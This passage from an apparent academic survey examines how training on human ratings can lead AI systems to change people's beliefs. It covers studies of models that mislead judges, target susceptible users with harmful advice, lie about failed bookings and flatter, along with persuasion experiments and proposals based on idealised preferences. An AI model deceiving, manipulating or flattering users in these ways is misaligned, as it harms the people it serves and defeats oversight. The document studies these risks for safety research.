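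Developers use people's ratings to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from a huge body of writing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies reward modelling to these programs. People compare or rate replies, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model is trained to score highly on the reward model. A rating is different from a belief about what is good, and may record little more than pleasure at being agreed with. But people rate a reply after reading it, so the rating depends on what they think by then, as it would under the shifting reading.

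As before, it matters whether influence is rewarded (changing the person raises the system's score) or incidental (the change is a side effect). If a system influences people only because researchers told it to, the experiment shows that such influence is possible, but not that training would lead to it.

### Tastes that are easier to satisfy

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated people choosing items from a recommender's lists. Each person's tastes shifted over time, partly in response to the lists. One recommender used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement, and another optimised only for the next choice. For comparison, the researchers also simulated random lists, which they treated as roughly equivalent to having no recommender.

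With random lists, people's tastes stayed fairly varied. The long-run recommender pushed them all towards the same point, and the short-sighted one did so to a lesser degree. The researchers also scored each recommender by how well the items people chose suited the tastes they would otherwise have had. The long-run recommender scored 35 per cent worse than the short-sighted one.

The long-run recommender gained from the shift, because some tastes lead to more engagement than others. The shift was incidental for the short-sighted one, which took no account of later choices. The experiment shows that an optimiser will find and use such an opportunity if people's tastes respond to what they see. The researchers took their model of changing tastes from earlier work, so the experiment isn't evidence that real tastes respond in this way. Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured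 how much unwanted influence of this kind happens in practice.

### Arguments that convince without being right

A system can also get better ratings by changing what people believe about its work. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice, and another to write short programs.

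For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgments of arguments of this kind, and the other learnt from Chatbot Arena, a website where users say which of two replies they prefer. For the programs, they rewarded those that passed the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

The researchers then had people judge answers to 250 questions in each task, from the models before and after RLHF. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, with the story in front of them. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

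| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs judged right, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models were barely more accurate after training. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the judges' own tests. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't taking less care. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

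This would be strong evidence that ordinary RLHF rewards influence on people's factual beliefs, but the training had a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories off very early. They estimate that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its score only by making its answers seem correct.

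Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer model and a prompt that let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent in training, whereas it had fallen in the original. They attribute the original result to the missing text, but one of their tests only partly supports this. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not recur. Some of the difference must therefore come from the newer model or the reasoning.

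They reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human judgements. The programming task had a milder form of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. The judges in the original study did accept more wrong answers, so the study still shows what can happen when neither a system nor its grader can check the facts. That situation isn't rare, because people often ask about things they can't check. But the study is poor evidence of how often training misleads people when the facts are available.

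### Bad advice for the users who reward it

The raters in RLHF are usually paid strangers, and the model knows nothing about them individually. Developers have also become interested in training directly on the ratings of users, who tell a chatbot a great deal about themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users. They started from a small model that had already been through safety training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users, in four settings:

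| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learnt to do | Change in the user that raised the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage the wish | None, since the user already had the wish |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Say it had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip | A false belief or a change of plan |
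| Advice on whether to try something harmful | The user's good experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks | The decision to try it |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's opinion | Agree even with extreme views | None, since the user already had the opinion |

The model learnt these behaviours within a few rounds of training. The third setting comes closest to the argument about Ada and the car park, because the model brought about a decision that led the user to rate it more highly. But Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic, since they arranged for the harmful choice to turn out pleasantly.

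Not everyone rewards bad advice, so the researchers also repeated the therapy-style conversations with a mixed population in which as few as 2 per cent of users did. The model learnt to encourage those users' harmful wishes and give the rest sound advice. Suppose 2 per cent of users are susceptible and score encouragement 1 and sound advice 0, while everyone else does the reverse. Giving everybody sound advice averages 0.98, and tailoring the advice to each user averages 1. Training can therefore find a harmful strategy that raises the average by only 0.02, provided the conversation contains some sign of who is susceptible. In the main experiment, the susceptible users' background hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that hint.

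Standard tests would often have missed the problem. When every user in training was susceptible, the model frequently scored no worse afterwards than before on published tests of sycophancy (telling people what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy) and toxic language. When only 2 per cent were susceptible, training made no difference to its scores. The tests didn't include the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

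The researchers tried mixing safety data into the training material. This improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the material. They also had another language model remove conversations that looked harmful before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting it led to a subtler kind. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learnt to steer people away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

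They also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading the situation. The reasoning a language model writes down isn't always what produces its answer, so these justifications suggest an intent to manipulate but don't prove it.

The researchers saw no significant increase in harm when they trained over as many as ten steps instead of one or two, although the theorem about changing people over a long enough horizon suggests that longer horizons could make things worse. They attributed this to a weak training method, because training was unstable at ten steps. The theorem concerns the best policy, which a weak method may never find.

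No real person's beliefs changed in these experiments. Williams and colleagues argued that Wen's study with human judges made their own simulations more credible. That support is weaker now that Chandna and colleagues, including one of the simulation study's two lead authors, have found faults in the training.

The targeting result matters for proposals to fit models more closely to individuals. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that averaging people's ratings serves an imaginary average user and neglects minorities. She accepts that personalisation risks manipulation and value lock-in, but thinks developers can manage these risks with safety limits that apply to everyone. Her case against averaging is good, but a model that knows each user well has the information it needs for targeting, and Williams and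 colleagues found that the safeguards they tried often failed to stop targeting.

### Flattery

An assistant can be sycophantic without changing anyone's mind. It would praise Ada's museum rather than persuade her to want a car park. The praise may make her surer of her beliefs, but the assistant can get a good rating for agreeing with her whether or not this happens.

Researchers have disagreed about whether models learn sycophancy from training on preferences or earlier, from the text they are trained on. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured it in 13 versions of publicly available models from five families, taken at successive stages of training. One common form, dropping an answer when the user objects, was largely absent before post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) and present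 in every version after it. When the objection named another answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

Post-training usually starts by training the model to imitate example conversations and uses people's preferences only later, so a behaviour that appears in every post-trained version can't depend on preference rewards alone. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports a similar side effect. Training models to sound warmer raised their rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions, and by 11.0 points when the user also stated a belief. The researchers trained for warmth, not approval, so they weren't aiming for the extra agreement.

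The best-known case of flattery in a widely used product is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The update's results on standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked it, although some expert testers thought it seemed slightly off.

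This resembles the problem in the simulations, where ratings and general tests looked fine while the behaviour got worse. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on user feedback has misled people in deployed systems, though they doubt Wen's evidence about paid raters. But OpenAI assessed several changes together and didn't report an experiment that varied only the ratings. It says training rewarded agreeable replies, which doesn't show that the model was rewarded for changing what users believed.

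Flattery can still do serious harm. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) discusses reports of "delusional spirals", in which frightened or uncertain users described strange experiences and the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation instead of suggesting an ordinary explanation. According to family members, the users came to treat supportive phrases as evidence that they were right. These reports describe individual cases, so they don't show how common such spirals are or how many of the users would have reached the same beliefs without a chatbot.

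### How much a conversation changes people's minds

The argument that a system may manipulate people also assumes that it can change their beliefs. The clearest evidence that it can comes from experiments in which researchers tell a model to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. They trained some of the models specifically to persuade, which made them up to 51 per cent more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The researchers rewarded the specially trained models for influence but chose which views to promote, so the models weren't looking for beliefs that would be easy to satisfy.

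In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI and skilled people persuade others. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers compared the results with those from a chat about something unrelated.

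| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they could prepare in advance and win up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without that restriction and about 12 with it. Persuaders who made more claims changed people's views more, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were also bad at noticing false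 claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, though some might have changed sides anyway. In the earlier example, trying to persuade Ada was worthwhile for the system once the chance of success exceeded 20 per cent. A system therefore wouldn't need extraordinary powers to have a motive to try, although the numbers in that example were invented.

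Most of the effect faded. When the researchers contacted 2,782 of the participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In another experiment, the AI raised donations to a children's charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

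A system's score therefore depends heavily on when people's beliefs are measured. A system scored on people's attitudes straight after the conversation would get credit for the whole 12.9 points, and one scored months later for about a seventh of that. Scoring later gives some protection if the system has only one conversation with a person, but an assistant such as Ada's talks to her every day and could renew the effect. The participants talked to strangers for a median of 14 minutes, so we can't tell from the experiment how daily influence would build up.

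### Facts, policies and values

These results concern attitudes to policies, which mix factual and evaluative beliefs, and the 0-to-100 scale doesn't distinguish changes in one from changes in the other. The AI mostly supplied information, and its effect grew with the number of claims, so much of the shift may have come from changes in beliefs about facts. On the fixed reading, such changes wouldn't alter the objective.

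Other experiments deal more directly with beliefs about facts. The judges in Wen's study accepted wrong answers, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which conversations with AI led people to adopt or reject conspiracy theories. They also cite evidence that AI can change people's moral views, which are closer to a principal's beliefs about what is good.

Experiments on sycophantic advice give more direct evidence that a system can change people's evaluative beliefs. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done about 50 per cent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives, a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.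 If Ana asked such an assistant about her brother, she might become surer that she owed him nothing.

The participants rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use that model again. Although the researchers had arranged the sycophancy themselves, training on these ratings would favour replies that made people surer of themselves. It is unclear whether people liked the agreement itself, with the added conviction as a side effect, or liked the replies more because the replies had convinced them. The experiments also don't show whether people still felt as sure of themselves months later.

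### Ordinary conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use rather than designed experiments. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 between members of the public and Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. Claude models sorted the conversations so that no one had to read them. More than 95 per cent of the models' ratings on a four-level severity scale were within one level of a human rater's. This is a fairly lenient test, since one level can be the difference between moderate and severe.

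The researchers looked for three risks. A conversation might distort a person's view of reality, lead her to make value judgements that aren't authentically hers, or lead her to act against her own values. Since they could rarely tell from a transcript what someone really values, they mainly measured signs that these harms could occur, such as a user handing her moral judgements over to the chatbot.

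Severe potential for distorting reality was the most common of the three, occurring in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Severe potential for the other two occurred in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

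They also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted view of reality, and some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. In 0.018 per cent, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the chatbot had drafted and then writing that "it wasn't me".

Value judgements are the closest match to Ada's case. In the conversations where this risk was moderate or severe, users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, such as whether they had been wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and they seldom pushed back against the answer. The chatbot labelled people "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what they deserved. Yet the researchers found no case in the main sample in which a user's value judgement had demonstrably become inauthentic. This result isn't very reassuring,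 because the method could detect such a change only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation, and someone whose values had gradually shifted might see nothing to regret.

A separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations suggests that the risks grew between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or different people may have started giving ratings.

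There is less independent evidence about ordinary use. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects users' comments about flattery from ChatGPT. Some had noticed it and begun using the chatbot only for practical tasks. One wrote that people begin to accept the flattery out of loneliness. These comments show that some users notice flattery, but they don't measure whether it changed anyone's beliefs, and they leave out people who never noticed it.

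The rated conversations also help show whether training would reward such influence. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did those in which users had actually adopted a distorted view of reality, probably because they didn't realise it. Conversations in which users had acted against their values, or had shown signs of an inauthentic value judgement, got a thumbs-up far less often. This sample evidently included some of these inauthentic judgements, unlike the main one. But people were rating whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated different advice.

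To test whether the training signal rewards harmful deference, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited it and generated 32 replies to each. They scored the replies with a preference model, which works as a reward model does in RLHF. This one came from training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not change the rate of harmful ones much. That preference model therefore left harmful influence possible but did not clearly reward it. A developer who trained directly on users' thumbs-up ratings would create a stronger incentive for it.

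## Pursuing what the principal would believe on reflection

A thumbs-up records what someone thinks just after a conversation, when the system has already had a chance to influence her. Designers could instead base the objective on her idealised beliefs, meaning what she would believe with fuller information and better reflection. The salesman who told Ada only about bankrupt museums changed what she believes, but not what she would believe on reflection, because a fully informed Ada would also know about the museums that did well. An assistant with this objective would gain nothing by misleading her in this way.

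### Advice from a better-informed self

Philosophers developed this idea to explain what is good for a person. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. In Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986), a traveller named Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, while clear fluids would help. Railton imagines an ideal adviser, Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances. For Railton, what is good for Lonnie depends on what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, which is clear fluids.

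Railton separates the adviser from the person he advises because information changes what people need. Someone who knew every street in a city would not need a map, but he could still want his uninformed self to buy one.

Designers can treat evaluative beliefs in the same way. Write b* for the beliefs about what is good that Ada would hold at the end of some specified process of reflection. The assistant then picks the act x with the largest value of

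Σ Pr(w | x, E) × V(w; b*).

This is the fixed reading with b* in place of Ada's beliefs on 1 March. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, it is a privileged reward objective. Because b* is the same in every outcome, persuading her can't raise any building's score. Unlike the plain fixed reading, the formula takes account of moral arguments she hadn't heard by March, such as her friend's point about people without cars, provided she would accept them on reflection. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommend theories of this kind as a promising basis for the goals of very powerful machines.

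Full information alone doesn't determine the target, however, because Lonnie-Plus advises Lonnie as he is. If a drug gave Lonnie a lasting passion for milk, Lonnie-Plus might want him to have some once he had recovered. Designers therefore also have to specify which version of the person the reflection starts from.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes an objective of this kind for an AI acting on behalf of all humanity. In its first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this kind of want his volition. To work out Fred's volition, the AI would start with a model of his mind, make certain changes to it, and predict what he would then choose.

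| Change | What it corrects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fred knows more | Mistakes of fact | He asks for box B |
| He thinks faster | Too little thought | After another week's thinking, he finds a simpler way to get a banana |
| He is more the person he wishes he were | Desires he disowns | He wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but would be horrified by this if he hated less |
| He has grown up further with other people | Judgement formed in isolation | He has argued with others instead of deciding alone in a padded cell |

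The AI then looks for wishes on which people's volitions agree. It weighs how strongly people hold a preference as well as how many hold it, so a firm preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might offset a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. People also have a say in how the AI idealises them. It determines whether Fred wants a desire to count towards his volition before working out what his volition recommends.

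Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust the result. *Spread* is how unpredictable it is. *Muddle* is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person as he is now. He wanted the AI to need much more agreement and predictability to steer people towards a particular future than to stop them from doing something they would regret. Within days he had doubts about building these rules in from the start, because they might make it too hard for people to replace the procedure with a better one.

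Yudkowsky thought a system must allow moral beliefs to be replaced, because a fixed list of moral principles would preserve its writers' mistakes for good. People may one day be as ashamed of a practice they now consider harmless as they are of slavery today. He meant coherent extrapolated volition only as a first step, which could be kept, revised or abolished according to what people would want on reflection.

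In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom adds that the proposal gives people with opposing views less reason to fight over the AI. A member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist could both support it, because each expects better-informed people to agree with him. But Bostrom points out that the proposal leaves much unspecified, including whose volitions count. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) lists it as a candidate for the best solution but recommends looking for easier ones too, because it may be very difficult to implement.

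### A protected setting for the judgement

Bostrom uses the term *indirect normativity* for giving a machine a way to find the right values instead of giving it the values themselves. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes the hope behind this approach, which is to teach a machine a good ethical method when nobody can teach it the answers.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify such a goal precisely. Designers use measurements of one person's brain to define a mathematical model of her. They then define a hypothetical environment in which this model has an enormous amount of time and computing power to think about what is good. The AI tries to maximise the evaluation she finally settles on. *Indirect decision theory* summarises the result by defining the utility of a world as how good the person would judge it to be after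 an idealised process of reflection.

The AI doesn't have to run the simulation. It can reason about the likely result, as a mathematician can often estimate a sum without adding up every term. Since the simulated person receives no messages from the real world, the AI's actions in the real world can't change her conclusion. Counterfactual learning protects its target in the same way. But the person might use her computing power to build an AI adviser, which could influence her inside the simulation. Christiano didn't consider his proposal an adequate solution to controlling AI, though he thought every earlier precise goal he knew of was obviously terrible.

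A later version, in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), uses people who might really exist. The paper describes a hypothetical AI that considers many possible futures and answers questions about them honestly. Today's Ada picks the future self she would most trust to decide for her, based on things she can already understand, such as whether that person has had enough to eat. That self picks another, and so on down a long chain. The AI then chooses the action it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

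Each person in the chain has to judge only a small step, but small errors could add up. Christiano and his co-authors reply that people already run this risk when their daily choices shape who they become. They also want each future to be judged by someone from a different future, so that the AI can't improve a future's score by making its inhabitants easy to please.

### Whether one fully informed viewpoint exists

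David Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that a person could not know everything she would need to compare the lives open to her. To know what some lives are like, she would have to live them, and part of living an Amish life is not knowing what many other lives are like. If she tried the lives one after another, the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. If she forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, she still might not weigh them fairly.

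Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) adds that what someone can appreciate depends on her character. The adviser must have a particular character, and one that lets her appreciate a life of quiet devotion may keep her from appreciating a life of adventure. If she changes enough to appreciate both, the real person may have no reason to accept her as a spokesman.

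These are strong objections to defining a person's good by what she would want with *full* information, but a designer can settle for less information. To decide about the empty plot, Ada needs accounts from other museums, a survey of residents and perhaps a few visits, but she doesn't need to live a thousand lives. Sobel's problem returns when the choice is between ways of life, as it would be for an AI that shaped a whole society. Even for the plot, someone has to decide which facts are relevant, and the salesman showed how much depends on that decision.

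### Why ideal conditions should matter

David Enoch argues in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that the natural reason to prefer beliefs formed in good conditions is that they are more likely to be true, just as a watch with a good battery is more likely to show the right time. Someone who thinks a person's attitudes *make* things good for her can't give this reason, since on that view there is no independent fact for the attitudes to track. Idealising the attitudes then looks like a device for avoiding embarrassing results, such as that milk is good for Lonnie, Peter Railton's example of a dehydrated traveller who wants milk even though it would make him feel worse.

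Sobel replied in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that information helps a person's attitudes apply to the options as they really are. Fred's case supports this, because he already cares about the diamond and telling him where it is lets his choice reflect that. The reply works less well for changes that go beyond correcting mistakes. Making Fred less hateful changes his outlook and needs a separate justification, such as his own wish to become less hateful.

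Designers can use either reason, but the two lead to different systems. If reflective beliefs matter because they are more likely to be true, the system should treat them as evidence about what is good, alongside other evidence such as other people's reflection. If they matter because they express what Ada cares about, the system should make only corrections that she would recognise as serving her own concerns. A designer has to choose between these reasons to know how far the idealising should go.

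### How reflection depends on its path

In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), David Velleman pointed out that the same facts can affect people's desires differently depending on whether they are presented in, say, a story or a diagram. The order can matter too. Ada could hear the same arguments from architects and shopkeepers and end up with different beliefs depending on who speaks first. If the architects speak first, she comes to see the plot as a place of beauty and treats the shopkeepers' complaints as a nuisance. If the shopkeepers speak first, she sees it as a solution to their problems and finds the architects pretentious.

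Suppose Ada would end up scoring the museum 4 and the car park 0 if her reflection started with the architects, but the museum 0 and the car park 9 if it started with the shopkeepers. One response is to act only on conclusions she would reach in every order. Yudkowsky similarly tells the AI to leave options open where people's future depends on decisions they haven't yet made. For Ada, this means leaving the plot empty. Another response is to average the scores. If both orders are equally likely, the museum gets 2 and the car park 4.5, but this requires a common scale for the two sets of beliefs, which neither set provides.

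A defender could say that Ada should choose the order by her own reflection, but that reflection would also need a starting procedure. Yudkowsky allows that different starting procedures might lead to different final procedures, each acceptable by its own standards, though they might also converge. Joe Carlsmith, in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), doubts that any procedure is privileged, and thinks a person may eventually have to decide what to value instead of discovering what they would have valued. If that is right, an assistant that calculates b* is partly making that decision for Ada.

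### What the system can still influence

If reflection starts from whatever Ada believes when she judges the building, the assistant again has a reason to persuade her, provided her new belief is likely enough to survive reflection. With the earlier scores, that probability must exceed 5/9. Reflection would probably undo the salesman's influence, but a year of accurate news about parking might leave her with priorities that no further fact would change. Starting reflection from her beliefs on 1 March removes the incentive to persuade her.

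Yudkowsky wanted the AI to look ahead to what people would come to value, but the AI would itself be one of the main forces shaping those values. He called this an order-of-evaluation problem and had not solved it.

Other people can influence the starting point too. *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives the example of a brilliant marketer who shows someone a ten-second advertisement, and five years later she decides to devote her life to making paperclips. Nothing in her deliberation looks wrong. But she could just as easily have seen many other advertisements, and almost all the versions of her who saw those think the paperclips are a bad outcome. The paper proposes using what she would conclude on average across situations that looked equally good to her beforehand.

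Averaging can also go wrong. If even slight changes to the air slowly drove people mad, most kinds of air would do so, and the average person would be mad. So the AI would have to give more weight to conditions like those people have always lived in. Christiano and his co-authors say much more work is needed to tell whether the idea is viable.

Suppose the designers have fixed the starting point but let the assistant run the reflection by arranging a week of hearings for Ada. It puts the shopkeepers first because that order leads to a score of 9 instead of 4. The assistant can influence the score this way even if every speaker is honest and every argument is heard. The designers could prevent this by drawing lots for the order, as long as the assistant doesn't choose the speakers.

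The assistant can also influence the evidence about what Ada would believe on reflection. Suppose nobody can carry out the full reflection, so the designers train a program to predict its conclusion from Ada's diary and reward the assistant according to the prediction. The assistant can ask her every evening how she found the traffic. Her diary fills up with entries about parking, the program predicts that she would favour a car park, and the assistant receives a reward of 9 minus the deduction for its questions. Her idealised beliefs haven't changed, but this assistant aims at the prediction rather than at b*.

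### Overruling the principal or leading her to the answer

An assistant may also do what the formula requires and still treat Ada badly. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers who claim to know what people's "real" selves want can ignore or oppress actual people in the name of those selves. He called equating what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses a "monstrous impersonation".

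Suppose Ada wants a museum, but the assistant thinks it 80 per cent likely that on reflection she would score a youth club at 10 and the museum at 3, and 20 per cent likely that she would score the club at 0 and the museum at 4. The club's expected score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and the museum's is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2. Ada says that she has heard the case for the club and still wants the museum. If the assistant expected her to say this whichever hypothesis was true, her answer does not change these probabilities, so the assistant builds the club.

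Yudkowsky thinks a human friend should defer to Fred if he has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are bad at predicting each other's volitions and too fond of interfering. But he doesn't apply this rule to a powerful AI. In his view, a genie that explained why Fred's wish would kill him, and then granted the wish on his orders, would not have helped him.

One reply to the charge of paternalism is that Ada's idealised beliefs would probably include the belief that it is bad to overrule her. If that belief took more than 4.8 points off the club's score, the assistant would build the museum. This protects her better than the same objection did on the shifting reading, where the assistant could talk her out of it. But the protection shrinks if the assistant predicts that a wiser Ada would care less about getting her own way, and the real Ada has no way to contest that prediction.

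Designers could require Ada's signature. That would stop the assistant from bypassing her, but her actual beliefs would matter again, so the assistant would have a reason to change them. Suppose a frank discussion carries no penalty and has a 60 per cent chance of winning her over. If we ignore what her response would reveal about b*, the discussion is worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3.2 = 6.08. A frightening film about idle teenagers always works but carries a penalty of 1, so it is worth 8 − 1 = 7. The assistant shows the film unless it expects that Ada, on reflection, would deduct more than 0.92 for the method. Afterwards, her agreement will look like proof that the prediction was right, even in the one case in five where she would never have reached that conclusion herself.

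The same difficulty affects any rule that limits the assistant to conclusions Ada would readily accept once someone explained them. If the test applies to Ada as she was in March, the assistant gains nothing by persuading her, but the test may block conclusions that take long study to appreciate. Applying it to Ada as she is when the test is run gives the assistant a reason to prepare her to agree.

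### Manipulation as a push away from one's own conclusions

Idealised beliefs also suggest a definition of manipulation. Influence would count as manipulation if it moved someone away from what she would conclude on ideal reflection, and as good advice if it moved her towards it. Teaching would not count as manipulation when it works like a good architecture course, which brings Ada closer to her reflective view. The definition also explains how true statements can be manipulative, since the three bankruptcies the salesman mentions lead her away from that view.

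The definition works only if Ada would reach a single conclusion on reflection. If she would favour the museum after hearing the architects first, but the car park after hearing the shopkeepers first, the same speech moves her towards one reflective view and away from the other. Somebody also has to know the conclusion well enough to tell whether a given conversation moved her closer to it, which requires a measure of distance. The definition also has to allow for detours, because a student may have to adopt a crude theory before she can understand a better one.

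It also assumes that her reflective conclusions deserve this authority. If reflection would only make a cruel man's cruelty more consistent, then by this definition a friend who moved him to pity would be manipulating him. And because the definition depends only on where influence leads, showing the frightening film doesn't count as manipulation in the cases where the assistant predicted correctly. It does count under Klenk's test, because the assistant chose the film for its effect, without regard to whether it gave Ada a reason to want a youth club.

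## Rules that keep a system from aiming at people's beliefs

Nobody can yet calculate what Ada would believe after ideal reflection, so designers may prefer to keep her actual beliefs as the target and restrict how the assistant affects them. They could change what counts towards its score, make it plan less far ahead, limit how much she may change, or hold it to the standards of a particular job.

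### No credit for gains that run through a changed person

The most direct remedy is to exclude from the assistant's score anything it gains by changing Ada's beliefs. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) do this for any part of the world they call delicate, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and that a system could easily do harm by deliberately influencing it. Beliefs meet both conditions, and share prices, which traders are legally forbidden to manipulate, may meet them too.

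In a causal diagram of Ada's case, the assistant's decision affects its score by two routes, one through the building and one through Ada's beliefs. Arrows also run in both directions between the building and her beliefs, because a new building can change what she believes, and what she believes affects which contracts she signs. The method deletes the arrows into her beliefs from the decision and from the building. Her beliefs can still change in the altered diagram, but only as they would have if the assistant had taken some default action, such as doing nothing.

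Write x₀ for the default action and Z(x₀) for the course that Ada's beliefs would then have taken. The assistant picks the act x with the largest expected value of

U(x, Z(x₀)),

which is the total score that x would earn if her beliefs had taken that course whatever the assistant did. Persuading Ada and building the car park now scores 0 − 1 = −1 instead of 8, because the formula judges the car park by the beliefs of an unpersuaded Ada. The museum still scores 4.

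The fixed reading gives the same result here, but the path-specific score also removes gains from what Ada would *do* with her new beliefs. The youth club, for example, needed her signature. Suppose she would not sign if the assistant did nothing.

| Plan | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing and build the museum | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Discuss the club frankly | 6.08 | 3.2 |
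| Show the frightening film | 8 − 1 = 7 | 3.2 − 1 = 2.2 |

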